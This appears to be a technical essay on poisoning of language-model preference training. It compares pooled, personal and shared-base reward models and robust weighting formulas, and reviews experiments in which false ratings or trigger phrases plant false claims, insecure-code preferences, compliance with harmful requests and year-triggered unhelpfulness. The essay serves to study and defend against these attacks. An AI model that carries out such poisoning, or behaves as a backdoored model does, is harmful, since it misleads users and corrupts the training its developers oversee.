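Here n is the number of comparisons from each labeler, d is the number of features, k is the number of labelers, δ is the chance that the limit fails, and c is a constant. κ is larger when the labeler's comparisons leave more behaviors poorly covered. Quadrupling the comparisons from each person halves the limit. Some incentive to misreport remains because errors in the estimates can flip the sign of a median. A labeler may still exaggerate a preference but never does better by reversing one, and such exaggeration provably doesn't weaken the guarantee for the group.

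That guarantee limits how far the model's average value to the labelers can fall short of the best possible:

shortfall ≤ c · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + c · k · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) · κ*

κ* measures how well the data cover the best behavior. More labelers shrink the part before the plus sign and enlarge the part after it. Ignoring the logarithms, a developer who goes from 10 labelers to 100 needs 100 times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the later part from growing. Consumer chatbots have the opposite kind of data, with very many users who each rate little.

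The proof also wrongly treats the median preference as always approaching the average as labelers are added. This is true if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. Suppose six in ten people mildly dislike emoji, at −0.2, and four in ten love them, at +1. The average is +0.28, so emoji raise total satisfaction, but the median stays at −0.2 however many people with the same mix of tastes are added, so the model avoids emoji.

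### One voter per model

Buening et al. don't apply their theorem to personal models, but the k-fold loss disappears there because k is 1. If Ana has her own model, she is both the fixed labeler the method always follows and the only person the model serves. In the earlier example, Ana gets bullet points, Ben gets tables and Chloe gets essays. The total is 3, slightly more than the 2.97 from the best shared choice, and nobody could do better by lying.

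Their formulas also show that, for a single labeler, the loss from using a median instead of an average and the multiplication by k both disappear. The remaining shortfall is proportional to √((d + log(1/δ)) / n), the usual limit for learning from one set of comparisons. Because Ana has given few ratings, n is small and the shortfall may still be large, so the gain in honesty could come with a loss in accuracy.

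The consequence holds only if Ana's model affects nobody else. If it books the meeting room she shares with Ben and Chloe, one decision affects all three of them, so they are voting again. The same is true when her model writes a post that thousands of people read.

Separate models could still help with shared decisions. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a "random dictatorship," in which the system picks one person's model at random for each decision and does what it recommends. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, because a false report changes only the liar's own model, which then recommends worse choices for them if the system picks it. But in the worst case, the group loses nearly all the benefit of the best choice. This happens when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, because the system usually follows the majority.

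Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preferences for each person in four datasets to see how often this arises. The datasets covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. They found that the random rule lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare. Among the 2,387 people who had compared language model answers, though, it left some worse off than if the system had chosen between answers at random, as did the ordinary pooled model and the model that maximized total welfare.

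The motive premise needs a small correction, because Ana may have a reason to overstate a preference even when the model learns only from her. Wojtowicz and colleagues' result about exaggeration doesn't depend on other people being in the pool. If a model gives detailed answers 73% of the time because Ana chose them 73% of the time, it will give them more often if she pretends always to prefer them. This is harmless, since it only gives her more of what she likes, and she has no reason to reverse a preference. A model that always gave its highest-scoring answer would remove the incentive to exaggerate.

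Ana can also misinform her personal model by accident. In the kidney data, people who saw the same comparison again chose differently 6.9% of the time. In a pool, other users' answers help average out such slips, but a personal model can correct them only with more ratings from Ana.

### Self-interest and sabotage

The theorem is about people who want the model to suit them, but most poisoners want something else. Buening et al. distinguish their strategic labelers from attackers who corrupt part of the data without regard to any preference of their own, as in the work of Mandal and Bukharin.

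A strategyproof method gives people no reason to hide what they want, but it doesn't filter out harmful preferences. If a labeler sincerely wants the model to recommend a fraudulent investment, the method counts that preference like any other. A method that always follows one fixed labeler is strategyproof, but if that labeler is the fraudster, the attack succeeds completely. Under the random rule, a fraudster with 1% of the weight would decide about 1% of shared answers, and one with enough fake accounts could decide most of them.

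Isolation protects against saboteurs only if no one else can give feedback as Ana. If that holds, a stranger's ratings can't enter her training, whether the stranger is selfish, malicious or careless. The developer also doesn't have to guess how many raters are lying, as trimming requires.

Learning from each person alone can still be dangerous when both premises hold. If Ana wants help with a scam, she can honestly reward her model for providing it. This isn't poisoning, since the model is doing what she wants, but it harms other people, and the model gets no feedback from those who would object.

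### Personal models for their own sake

Some researchers favor personal models for reasons unrelated to poisoning. In the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) makes the familiar point that a pooled model favors the majority's tastes, and adds that someone whose tastes are unusual in formality, length and tone gets a poor fit on all three at once. Gârbacea also argues that people should be able to define their own values without a developer imposing the dominant ones.

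Part of this case indirectly supports isolation as a defense against poisoning. Robust pooling has trouble telling an honest minority from a group that submits false ratings. A personal model avoids this problem because it never compares its user with anyone else. But Gârbacea doesn't consider strangers who submit false ratings, and in her replies to critics she mostly discusses other risks.

One objection is that a separate model for each of a billion users would cost far too much to store and run. Gârbacea answers that a developer can keep one main model and train a small set of extra weights for each person, a technique called LoRA. She cites a system that serves thousands of these add-ons from a single graphics processor. She also argues that developers can do without long rating histories by using methods that learn from a few examples or by choosing questions carefully.

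This is a reasonable answer on cost, but it weakens the security argument. With a small add-on, most of Ana's model is still shared, and if the developer trained the shared part on everyone's feedback, strangers can influence her model again. Several other techniques that Gârbacea recommends, such as placing users with similar tastes near each other in a common representation, also learn from many people at once. Her proposal can isolate users from each other only if the shared parts learn from something other than users' ratings.

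Critics also worry about losing shared standards, because if everyone's assistant behaves differently, regulators and outside auditors can't test one model and know how the rest will act. Gârbacea calls this a false dichotomy, because a system can adapt its style to each user while keeping common rules on accuracy and safety. She adds that today's shared models already behave inconsistently. They do, but an auditor of a shared model at least knows which weights to examine. With personal models, the auditor would have to test the process that produces them. Gârbacea comes closest to discussing poisoning in her paper when she calls for specialist testers to try to push that process into harmful adaptations.

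The third objection is that a model could manipulate its user. A system that learns Ana's beliefs and weaknesses could use them to persuade her, or gradually shift her preferences toward whatever its owner finds profitable. Gârbacea takes this seriously but replies that a model built for the majority also manipulates people, by making them more alike. That is a harm of pooling, but she does not show that the two harms are similar in size. Her practical remedies are more convincing. Users should be able to see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, or reset it entirely, which would also help someone whose account an intruder had used.

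Gârbacea supports personal models on a condition she calls "bounded personalization." Tone, length, format and level of expertise can follow the user freely. Politically or emotionally sensitive subjects need safeguards, including openness about how the system adapts. Accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm third parties must stay the same for everyone. The boundary depends mainly on whether the effects reach people other than the user, and the voting argument for separate models also fails when they do. The condition would prevent Ana from training her assistant to help with a scam.

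Gârbacea suggests setting such safety limits through open deliberation whose results people can contest. A developer could then write the limits as fixed rules or train them into every model with carefully checked data. If the developer trains them on ordinary users' ratings instead, the limits become a shared component through which a stranger's false ratings can affect Ana's model.

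## The case for a shared base with a personal part

A developer can combine pooled and individual models by giving each user a personal part on top of a shared base. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, 2024) describes the choice between pooled and individual models as a trade-off between bias, the error from treating different people as alike, and variance, the error from learning from too little data.

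Giving the shared part of the mixture more weight protects Ana better against an intruder in her account but exposes her more to strangers' false ratings. The best balance depends on how many attackers there are, how unusual Ana's tastes are and how much she has rated. The most precise analysis of that balance comes from *federated learning*, in which many users train models together while keeping their data on their own devices.

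### What everyone trains and what one user trains

Researchers have built the personal part in three main ways. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives each user an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the language model processes before the user's question as if it were a few extra words. Ana's embedding is the sum of a common vector and a personal offset. A version of DPO trains the language model, the common vector and all the offsets together. Only Ana's comparisons adjust her offset, but everyone's adjust the language model and the common vector. A new user gets only the common vector, and so is as exposed to strangers' ratings as in a pooled model.

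In one of their experiments, ten annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers relabeled the data so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. For those three, the trained model produced empty summaries, although the training data contained none. For new users it wrote long summaries, as ordinary DPO did. These outputs matched the simulated preferences, but they also mean that a developer can't limit the effect of false ratings in Ana's name just by keeping her offset small.

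*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces *variational preference learning*, which uses two networks shared by all users and trains nothing for the individual user. The first network, the encoder, takes a few of Ana's comparisons and estimates a *latent variable*, z, a list of numbers representing the unstated preferences behind her choices. The second, a reward model, scores each answer given z. Training fits both networks to everyone's comparisons, with a penalty that keeps the estimates of z close to a standard distribution. The encoder computes Ana's z from her comparisons alone, but other people's feedback has shaped how it does so.

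The remaining design builds each user's reward from a small set of shared features, φ, and personal weights, w:

r(answer) = w₁φ₁(answer) + w₂φ₂(answer) + …

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) both learn the features from many users and keep them fixed when a new user joins. A corrupted feature therefore does more damage to users who give it more weight. Suppose two features happen to track detail and warmth, and an answer scores 0.8 and 0.2 on them. Ana weights them 0.9 and 0.1, so her reward is 0.74. Ben weights them 0.1 and 0.9, so his is 0.26. If false ratings lower the shared score for detail from 0.8 to 0.3, Ana's reward falls by 0.45 and Ben's by only 0.05.

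LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so a user can ignore a shared feature but not reverse it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. In a simulation with only one shared feature and users who often held opposite preferences, its method predicted 89% of the users' choices, while LoRe predicted 51%, about the same as guessing. Negative weights would also let Ana's ratings count against a feature that an attacker had planted, if she rates enough answers that contain it.

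| Design | Everyone's feedback trains | One user's feedback determines | A new user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User embedding (Li and colleagues) | The language model and the common vector | A personal offset | Nothing, and gets the common vector |
| Latent variable (Poddar and colleagues) | The encoder and the reward model | The value of z | A few comparisons, with no further training |
| Shared features (Bose and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues) | The features | A short list of weights | A few comparisons (10 to 20 for Shenfeld and colleagues) |

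Some systems share more than these. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) splits each user's LoRA add-on into one matrix common to all users and one specific to that user, so other people's feedback can affect part of the add-on too. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) fits weights to groups instead of individuals, so a false rating that shifts those weights affects the whole group rather than one user.

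### Personal parts that have no effect

A system can have a personal part and still behave like a pooled model. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that in variational preference learning the reward model sometimes learns to ignore z, the encoder's representation of the user. This failure is known as posterior collapse. When they reversed all of a user's choices and gave them to the encoder, a working encoder produced a roughly opposite z, but a collapsed one produced the same z as before.

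On a dataset with four simulated types of user, the original method collapsed at every setting Kim and Kim tried. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it predicted 57.1% of choices, while an ordinary pooled reward model predicted 57.4%. Their remedy, which trains the encoder to give opposite values to a user and that user's reversed copy, predicted 62.2%. Their reversal test is also an easy security check. If reversing all of Ana's choices changes nothing, her ratings cannot be offsetting anyone's false ones.

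The personal part can also be lost in ways other than collapse. On two datasets of real people's preferences, Eldagla and colleagues could set every personal term to zero without reliably losing accuracy. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) describes a later loss, which occurs when a recommender trains on a mixed reward. The part of each item's score that was the same for all users helped push the recommender toward showing everyone the same items, even in cases where the reward, used directly, still ranked items differently for different people. No attacker was involved, but an attacker who wanted to reach many users would have good reason to target the shared part.

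### How much weight other people should get

Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, work out how much an honest user should rely on others when some of them are attackers. There are n users, of whom up to f may send anything they like, with f less than half of n. Each honest user trains a model to minimize

(1 − λ) × own loss + λ × honest users' average loss

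Here the loss measures how badly the model fits the data, and λ is the *collaboration level*. At λ = 0 Ana learns alone, and at λ = 1 she relies fully on the pool. She can't calculate the honest users' average because she doesn't know who is honest, so she estimates it with a robust aggregation rule, such as the trimmed mean.

The simplest case is estimating a single number. Suppose each user has an ideal answer length and m noisy measurements of it. Ana's estimate is (1 − λ) times the average of her own measurements plus λ times the robust average of everyone's. Three things can make it wrong:

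- **Noise in Ana's data.** If one measurement has variance σ², the average of m has variance σ²/m. Ana gives her average a weight of 1 − λ, so it adds (1 − λ)²σ²/m to the squared error.
- **Ana's difference from others.** If her true ideal lies a distance d from the honest users' average ideal, relying on them adds λ²d².
- **The attackers.** The squared error of the robust rule is at most κ times the spread of the honest users' averages. That spread consists of their true disagreement, Δ², and the noise, σ²/m. The attackers therefore add up to λ²κ(σ²/m + Δ²).

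The number κ measures how much influence attackers can have under a given rule. Allouah and colleagues use κ = f/(n − 2f), where f is the number of attackers and n is the number of users. It is 0 without attackers and 1 when they are a third of the users, and it grows without limit as their share approaches half.

Adding the three parts gives

error ≈ (1 − λ)²σ²/m + λ²[d² + κ(σ²/m + Δ²)]

This leaves out the noise in the honest average, which is tiny with hundreds of users. It also leaves out a factor of three, which the proof needs because the errors can reinforce one another but which doesn't change the best λ. The error is smallest where its slope is zero:

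(1 − λ)σ²/m = λ[d² + κ(σ²/m + Δ²)]

Solving for λ gives the best collaboration level:

λ* = (σ²/m) / [(κ + 1)σ²/m + d² + κΔ²]

λ* is higher when a user's own data are noisier, and lower when the user's tastes are more unusual, there are more attackers, or honest users disagree more. Disagreement matters here only because attackers can hide false values among widely scattered honest ones. Substituting λ* into the error formula gives a minimum squared error of (1 − λ*)σ²/m, so a λ* of 0.59 means 59% less squared error than learning from the user's own data alone.

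### Six hundred users and a hundred attackers

The default simulation in the paper has 600 users, 100 of them adversarial, with 20 data points each and σ = 15. Ana's own average therefore has a variance of 225/20 = 11.25. The honest users' true values have a standard deviation of 2, so Δ² is about 4, and so is d² for an average user. With κ = 100/400 = 0.25, the formula gives

λ* = 11.25 / (1.25 × 11.25 + 4 + 0.25 × 4) ≈ 0.59

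The table compares this case with three others. Its errors come from the simplified formula above, so they are useful for comparing the designs but not guarantees.

| Setting | λ* | Error alone | Error with full pooling | Error at λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers, 20 points each | 0.74 | 11.25 | 4.00 | 2.95 |
| 100 attackers, 20 points each | 0.59 | 11.25 | 7.81 | 4.61 |
| 200 attackers, 20 points each | 0.37 | 11.25 | 19.25 | 7.10 |
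| 100 attackers, 200 points each | 0.18 | 1.13 | 5.28 | 0.93 |

With 200 attackers, full pooling is much worse than learning alone, but the mixture is still better than either. With ten times as much data per person, the mixture improves on Ana's own estimate by only 18%.

In the simulations, attackers reported their values with the sign reversed. The robust rule averaged each report with its nearest neighbors and then took a trimmed mean. Allouah and colleagues found that with 150 attackers, the best λ gave half the error of learning alone. The formula predicts almost the same, with a λ* of 0.49.

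The best λ varies by user. In the default setting, it is 0.75 for a user whose ideal equals the honest average (d = 0) and 0.22 for one three standard deviations away (d = 6). The formula also assumes that everyone has the same amount of data. If Ana has just joined and has 2 data points while the others have 20, the same derivation gives her a λ* of 0.94. New users benefit most from the pool but are also the most exposed to false data in it.

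The analysis so far assumes that Ana's own data is honest. Mixing her average with the robust average reduces the effect of an attack on either one but doesn't eliminate it. At λ = 0.59, an intruder who shifts her average by 10 units moves her estimate by 4.1. Attackers who shift the robust average by 10 units move her estimate by 5.9, and they move the estimate of every other user with the same λ by the same amount.

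### When learning alone is best

In the formula for a single number, λ* can become very small but never reaches zero. A little collaboration always helps, because the reduction in noise is proportional to λ at first and the harm to λ². Classification, such as deciding whether a website is fraudulent, is less forgiving. There, in the bound that Allouah and colleagues prove, the harm from other people's different data grows in proportion to λ from the start, so it can outweigh the benefit at every level. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they obtain

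λ* ≈ [√(P/m) − Φ] / [(f/n) × G²]

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. P measures how flexible the model is, and a more flexible model needs more data. Φ limits how far any model's expected loss on Ana's data can differ from its expected loss on the honest users' data. G² limits how much the honest users' training updates disagree.

If Φ is larger than √(P/m), Ana should learn alone even when there are no attackers. With P = 10 and Φ = 0.2, for example, she would do better alone once she has more than 250 examples of her own, though the missing constants would change that number. If Φ is smaller than √(P/m), the effect of attackers depends on their share, f/n, and doubling that share halves λ* unless λ* was already capped at 1.

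*Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) recommends cooperation when honest users' data differ greatly and each user has little data, which seems to be the opposite advice. But that recommendation is for a model meant to work well on the whole population's data, which Ana's data alone represent badly. When a model only has to suit Ana, the same differences are a reason to rely less on other people's data.

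Allouah and colleagues tested the theory with 20 users on two standard datasets. They trained a linear classifier to identify fraudulent websites on Phishing and a small neural network to recognize handwritten digits on MNIST. They varied the number of attackers, the amount of data per user and how unevenly the classes were distributed. On MNIST, when users had little data and 3 or 6 of the 20 were attackers, a λ strictly between 0 and 1 gave the best accuracy. The same was true on Phishing with 3 attackers.

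With 9 adversaries, robust pooling's accuracy on the users' own test data fell below 50%, and lowering λ recovered much of the loss. By the formula used earlier, κ is 0.21 with 3 adversaries, 0.75 with 6 and 4.5 with 9, so the theory predicts a collapse as adversaries approach half of the participants. In the Phishing experiments, the more data users had of their own, the fewer attackers it took to make learning alone better than robust pooling.

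### Differences from language models

Allouah and colleagues didn't test preference comparisons or language models, and the mixed reward models described earlier have no setting that corresponds to λ. In LoRe, a new user can choose among the shared features but can't use any others, so nothing corresponds to λ = 0. Li and colleagues' method has a similar-looking setting, α, which balances the loss calculated with Ana's own embedding against the loss calculated with the common vector. But even at α = 1, everyone's comparisons still train the underlying language model.

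The proof for classification assumes strongly convex losses, meaning that each user's loss curves upward everywhere and has a single lowest point. The losses of large neural networks don't have this shape. Shenfeld and colleagues report that learning shared features and personal weights together has many local minima, so the result can depend on the starting point. But once the features are fixed, fitting Ana's weights is ordinary logistic regression, which is convex. The theory therefore suits the personal part better than the shared part, where strangers' false ratings enter. The MNIST network also violated the assumption but still followed the predicted pattern, which is mildly encouraging.

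As with other trimming methods, the developer must also guess the number of attackers in advance. Here the guess determines κ as well, so overestimating to be safe makes λ too low for honest users.

A harder problem is that Allouah and colleagues chose the best λ in hindsight, after comparing results for many values. A developer could imitate this by holding back some of Ana's comparisons and choosing the λ that predicts them best. But Ana has made only 20 comparisons, so a test on five of them would be very noisy. An intruder who had rated answers in her name would also have corrupted the test.

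The amount of communication is another obstacle. In the algorithm they analyze, each user sends a complete model to every other user at every step and receives an update in return. That takes 380 exchanges per step for 20 users and about a trillion for a million users. They present the algorithm as a way to study the trade-off and acknowledge that it doesn't communicate efficiently.

Developers face weaker attackers than this theory assumes. The theory's attackers can send any update they like, but someone who rates answers can only supply false data, which the developer's own software turns into updates. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) concludes that arbitrary updates harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned data do. A λ calculated for the stronger attacker may therefore be lower than a feedback system needs.

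### Choosing the weight without hindsight

A later paper, *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Managoli, Prabhakaran and Diggavi, 2025), sets the weight from the data. It assumes that users fall into groups with different true values and that each user has one measurement, with a variance of 1. A server discards isolated reports, clusters the rest and takes the median of each cluster. The server also counts how many more reports each cluster contains than expected from honest users alone. Ana then combines her own measurement with the nearest cluster's median, and gives the median less weight if the cluster appears to contain too many reports.

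Learning alone has an average squared error of 1 in this setting. The method's error is at most roughly the ratio of corrupt to honest users, and no method can get below about a fifth of that ratio. With 100 corrupt and 500 honest users, the method's average error would be between about 0.04 and 0.2.

The attack harms some users more than the average. If the 500 honest users form ten groups of 50, the 100 corrupt accounts are equal in number to two whole groups. By concentrating on a few groups, they can make the server's estimates for those groups useless. Users in those groups then fall back on their own data, with an error close to 1, so they mainly lose the benefit of sharing. Most other users lose very little.

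The method solves the problem of hindsight, but it must be given the number of groups and the ratio of corrupt users, so it doesn't solve the problem of an unknown number of attackers. The proof also requires the groups' true values to lie more than 13 standard deviations apart, and people's tastes in answers are unlikely to divide so cleanly.

Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, come closer to the reward models with shared features. In their model, each of n users has a list of p weights to estimate from m data points, and the honest users' lists can all be built from about r shared directions. An attacker may replace all the data of a share ε of the users. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they prove that one of their methods keeps the error of every honest user below the smaller of these two quantities:

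- learning alone: √(p/m)
- sharing: r√(p/(mn)) + r/√m + h√r + εr^(3/2)√(p/m)

Here h measures how much the honest users' directions differ from one another. Because the bound is the smaller of two quantities, the method is never much worse than learning alone, whatever the attackers do. LoRe does not protect a new user this way, because it keeps the shared features fixed even if they are bad.

The last term shows how many attackers sharing can tolerate. It is larger than the error of learning alone once ε exceeds 1/r^(3/2), which is 35% for two shared directions but only 4.4% for eight. A system that describes tastes in finer detail may therefore be easier to poison. These percentages are rough and reflect what Tian and colleagues could guarantee for this method. Their lower bound on any method's error grows more slowly with ε, so a better method might tolerate more attackers. The theory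 covers linear models and some extensions, but not the training of a language model.

Even without attackers, the quality of shared features depends on the range of people who helped to train them. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves that such a system learns at the best possible rate only if its users are diverse enough. If every user values detail and warmth equally, the system can learn from their choices how much the two are worth together but not how much each is worth separately, so it can't serve someone who wants only detail. With enough diversity, the total loss from badly chosen answers stays bounded however long the system runs, but without it, the total keeps growing for every learning method in a broad class.

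Kang's model contains no attackers, and the diversity it requires lets attackers do more damage. Raising the standard deviation of honest users' true values from 2 to 4 in the default simulation increases the error that 100 attackers can cause in the robust average from 3.8 to 6.8, and lowers the best λ for an average user from 0.59 to 0.33.

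## How little false feedback changes a pooled model

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 comparisons, but only five concern one rare question, such as whether two uncommon medicines are safe together. Four honest people preferred answer A and one preferred answer B. The fitted score difference is about 1.4, which predicts that 80% of people prefer A. Three false votes for B tie the count at four each and reduce the score difference to zero. A fourth false vote puts B ahead. The three votes are 0.03% of the pool, and they would have the same effect even if the pool held ten million more comparisons about other things.

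To erase a preference, an attacker must add as many false votes as the honest *margin*, which is the number of honest votes for the better answer minus the number for the other. If 1,000 people split 800 to 200, the margin is 600. If 10,000 people split 5,050 to 4,950, it is only 100. So large numbers protect against poisoning on questions that many people have answered and largely agree about, but the overall size of the pool is a poor guide to how many false votes an attacker needs.

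Real reward models complicate this because they score features that many answers share. If 500 honest comparisons on other medicines have trained the model to score answers higher when they mention dangerous interactions, three false votes on one question won't undo that. But an attacker can also exploit the shared features by placing false votes on similar questions that nobody is watching. The protection therefore depends on how much honest feedback there is on the target question and on those the model treats as similar. Only experiments can show how far that similarity extends.

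### One user, an invented animal and false financial news

The coin-flip attack of Hilel and colleagues, described earlier, requires only writing prompts and rating the replies. They tested it on one model, Zephyr-7B-beta, which they trained with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The honest feedback came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that Zephyr's developers had already used, so it should hardly have changed the model.

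In one experiment, the attacker tried to teach the model the false claim that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training items, a poisoning ratio of 10%. The model preferred the planted claim on 5% of multiple-choice questions before this training and on 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. An attacker who could insert any training item directly reached 97%, so being limited to prompts and ratings reduced the effect by about a third in the stronger version. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed around 60%, so that test would not have exposed the attack.

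Hilel and colleagues then varied the amounts of false and honest feedback. This time the attacker planted four false financial headlines, for example that the S&P 500 had fallen 9% in a day. Each figure below is an average over 60 training runs per headline.

| Honest items | Success with no false items | Success with 1,000 false items | Poisoning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27% | 85% | 33% |
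| 10,000 | 32% | 73% | 9% |

Increasing honest feedback fivefold cut the poisoning ratio by almost three quarters, but it cut the rise in success by less than a third, from 58 points to 41.

Another experiment increased how often the model preferred a pattern of insecure code from 0–3% of cases to 53%. Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred false ratings are enough to shift behavior this way, but in this experiment they used 2,000, which was 40% of the training set.

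The attack works because an upvote makes the model more likely to write the same answer again. The effect is largest when the model was undecided, since an upvote for something it would have written anyway adds little. The model also processes a question in much the same way whatever surrounds it, so what it learns from the attacker's odd conversation carries over to ordinary ones. The honest feedback did nothing to counteract this, because UltraFeedback contains no ratings about wags and every honest margin on that subject was zero.

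This last point is also the experiment's main weakness as a test of pooling. Honest users of a real assistant would probably rate very few answers about an imaginary animal, but they might rate many about the stock market. The experiment shows that unrelated honest feedback is a poor defense, but it does not show how well related honest feedback would work.

The scoring probably makes the attack look stronger than it is. A multiple-choice question counts as a success whenever the model assigns a higher probability to the false statement than to the true one, even if it would write neither. This measure is rough, since success was 27% to 32% with no false items. In a later version of the work, which Hilel and colleagues presented at a 2026 ICLR workshop, the model also answered in its own words, and success fell from 65% to 11% for the animal and from 87% to 8% for the financial news. Even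 at 8%, a poisoned assistant would give 8,000 false answers if 100,000 people asked it about the market.

In the later version, Hilel and colleagues found that the attack also works with DPO, which answers the earlier objection that it might depend on KTO. They also tried the attack's prompts on GPT-5, which produced the false option 43% of the time, so even a much stronger model gives an attacker false responses to upvote. But they didn't train GPT-5 on the ratings, so nobody knows whether it would have learned the false claim. Companies may also filter feedback in ways that would stop such an attack, but they publish very little about this.

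### A fixed number or a fixed share

The hypothetical example with 5,000 users assumed that an attack needs a fixed percentage of false ratings. The best evidence against this assumption comes from earlier stages of training. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked on every size of model, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

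The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a model learns from examples of good answers. They planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000 clean ones or 100,000. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public service.

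If preference data followed this rule, pooling would look much worse as a defense. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 10 false ratings per affected user under either design. If 250 false ratings were enough for a pool of any size, the attacker would need only one for every 20 users in a pool of 5,000, and one for every 20,000 in a pool of five million. But Souly and colleagues didn't test comparisons or ratings, and they chose a backdoor that favors the attacker, because honest documents never contain the trigger and so can't teach the model what should follow it.

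An older set of experiments on preference data suggests that honest uses of a trigger do matter. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, attacked 21 models by altering 3% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons. In the altered entries the question ended with a trigger, and the preferred answer mentioned a chosen name, such as Tesla. They then trained the models with DPO. With Llama-3-8b and the same share of poison, success depended enormously on the trigger:

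- "SUDO" worked 97% of the time and "energy saving mode" 94%.
- "Please" worked 7% of the time and "What do you think?" 6%.

Fu and colleagues observe that triggers which don't fit the surrounding text tend to work better. This is probably because honest people often write "please" in prompts where the answer they prefer doesn't mention Tesla, and each of those comparisons counts against the attacker. Comparing triggers is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing the density of honest feedback, though nobody counted how often each trigger appeared in the clean data. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because ":)" is surely less common than "please" but worked only 5% of the time.

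With "What do you think?" as the trigger, the attack's average success rate over four names also varied widely by model, from under 1% for Yi-1.5-9b to 82% for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family.

Fu and colleagues report that the logarithm of the planted name's frequency rises in a straight line with the poisoning ratio. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. Their own fitted line for Llama-3-8b and Tesla hardly supports this. If f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoning ratio, the line is

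log f = 143.37r − 7.41

This gives a frequency of 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.07% at a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four, so the first tenth of a point has almost no effect and most of the increase comes from the last point. Because the dataset stayed the same size, the share and number of poisoned examples rose together, and the experiment can't show which one matters.

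Other attacks have worked with smaller shares. Shi and colleagues summarize earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor through DPO, and other work that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. In a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, these shares would be about 800 and 480 comparisons. A developer can't tell from either percentage how many false labels an attack would need in a pool ten times as large.

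Training with rDPO, a variant of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels, didn't help much. When Fu and colleagues used a trigger to make Llama-2-7b less helpful or less harmless, the attack's average success was 30% with ordinary DPO and 29% with rDPO. Another variant, IPO, lowered it to 23%. Fu and colleagues suggest this is partly because IPO is less prone than DPO to overfitting, or fitting the training data too closely.

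### How far false feedback spreads

False feedback can also change a model's answers to prompts that the feedback didn't cover. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues added a line with the current year to every prompt, using 2022 and 2023 for honest comparisons and 2024 and 2025 for poisoned ones. The trained Llama-3-8b scored about 63 for helpfulness in the honest years and 27 in the poisoned ones. It also scored 28 when the prompt gave the year as 2026 and 32 for 2027, though no training example had mentioned either year. For 2020 and 2021, the score stayed at 63. The model had apparently learned to be less helpful in later years, including years for which the attacker had supplied no false feedback.

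Honest data also does not always protect the subjects it is closest to. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments that kept the number of poisoned examples at 600 and added clean ones. The planted trait became more common as the share of poisoned data fell. When 60% or more of the data was poisoned, the trait appeared on average in at most 4.9% of tests. With 200 poisoned examples among 5,000, the model learned the trait if the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones, but almost never learned it if they were general instructions.

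That is the reverse of what the worked example about medicines would suggest. There, an honest vote for answer A directly opposes a false vote for answer B, whereas an honest example answer that merely resembles a poisoned one may not oppose it, and could help the model learn from it. These experiments used example answers, not comparisons, so it isn't clear whether the effect would occur with ratings. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that honest feedback on a subject always protects it.

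Honest comparisons appear more useful as a later stage of training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time and almost never appeared without the trigger. After DPO on clean comparisons, a small Qwen model's answers received similar scores with and without the trigger, so the backdoor no longer had a visible effect. Souly and colleagues also found that further clean training weakened a backdoor, though slowly and at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

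This helps a developer who can collect plenty of honest feedback after an attack ends. It helps less when the developer trains continuously on incoming feedback, as Cursor does with its coding model, because an attacker can keep supplying false feedback too.

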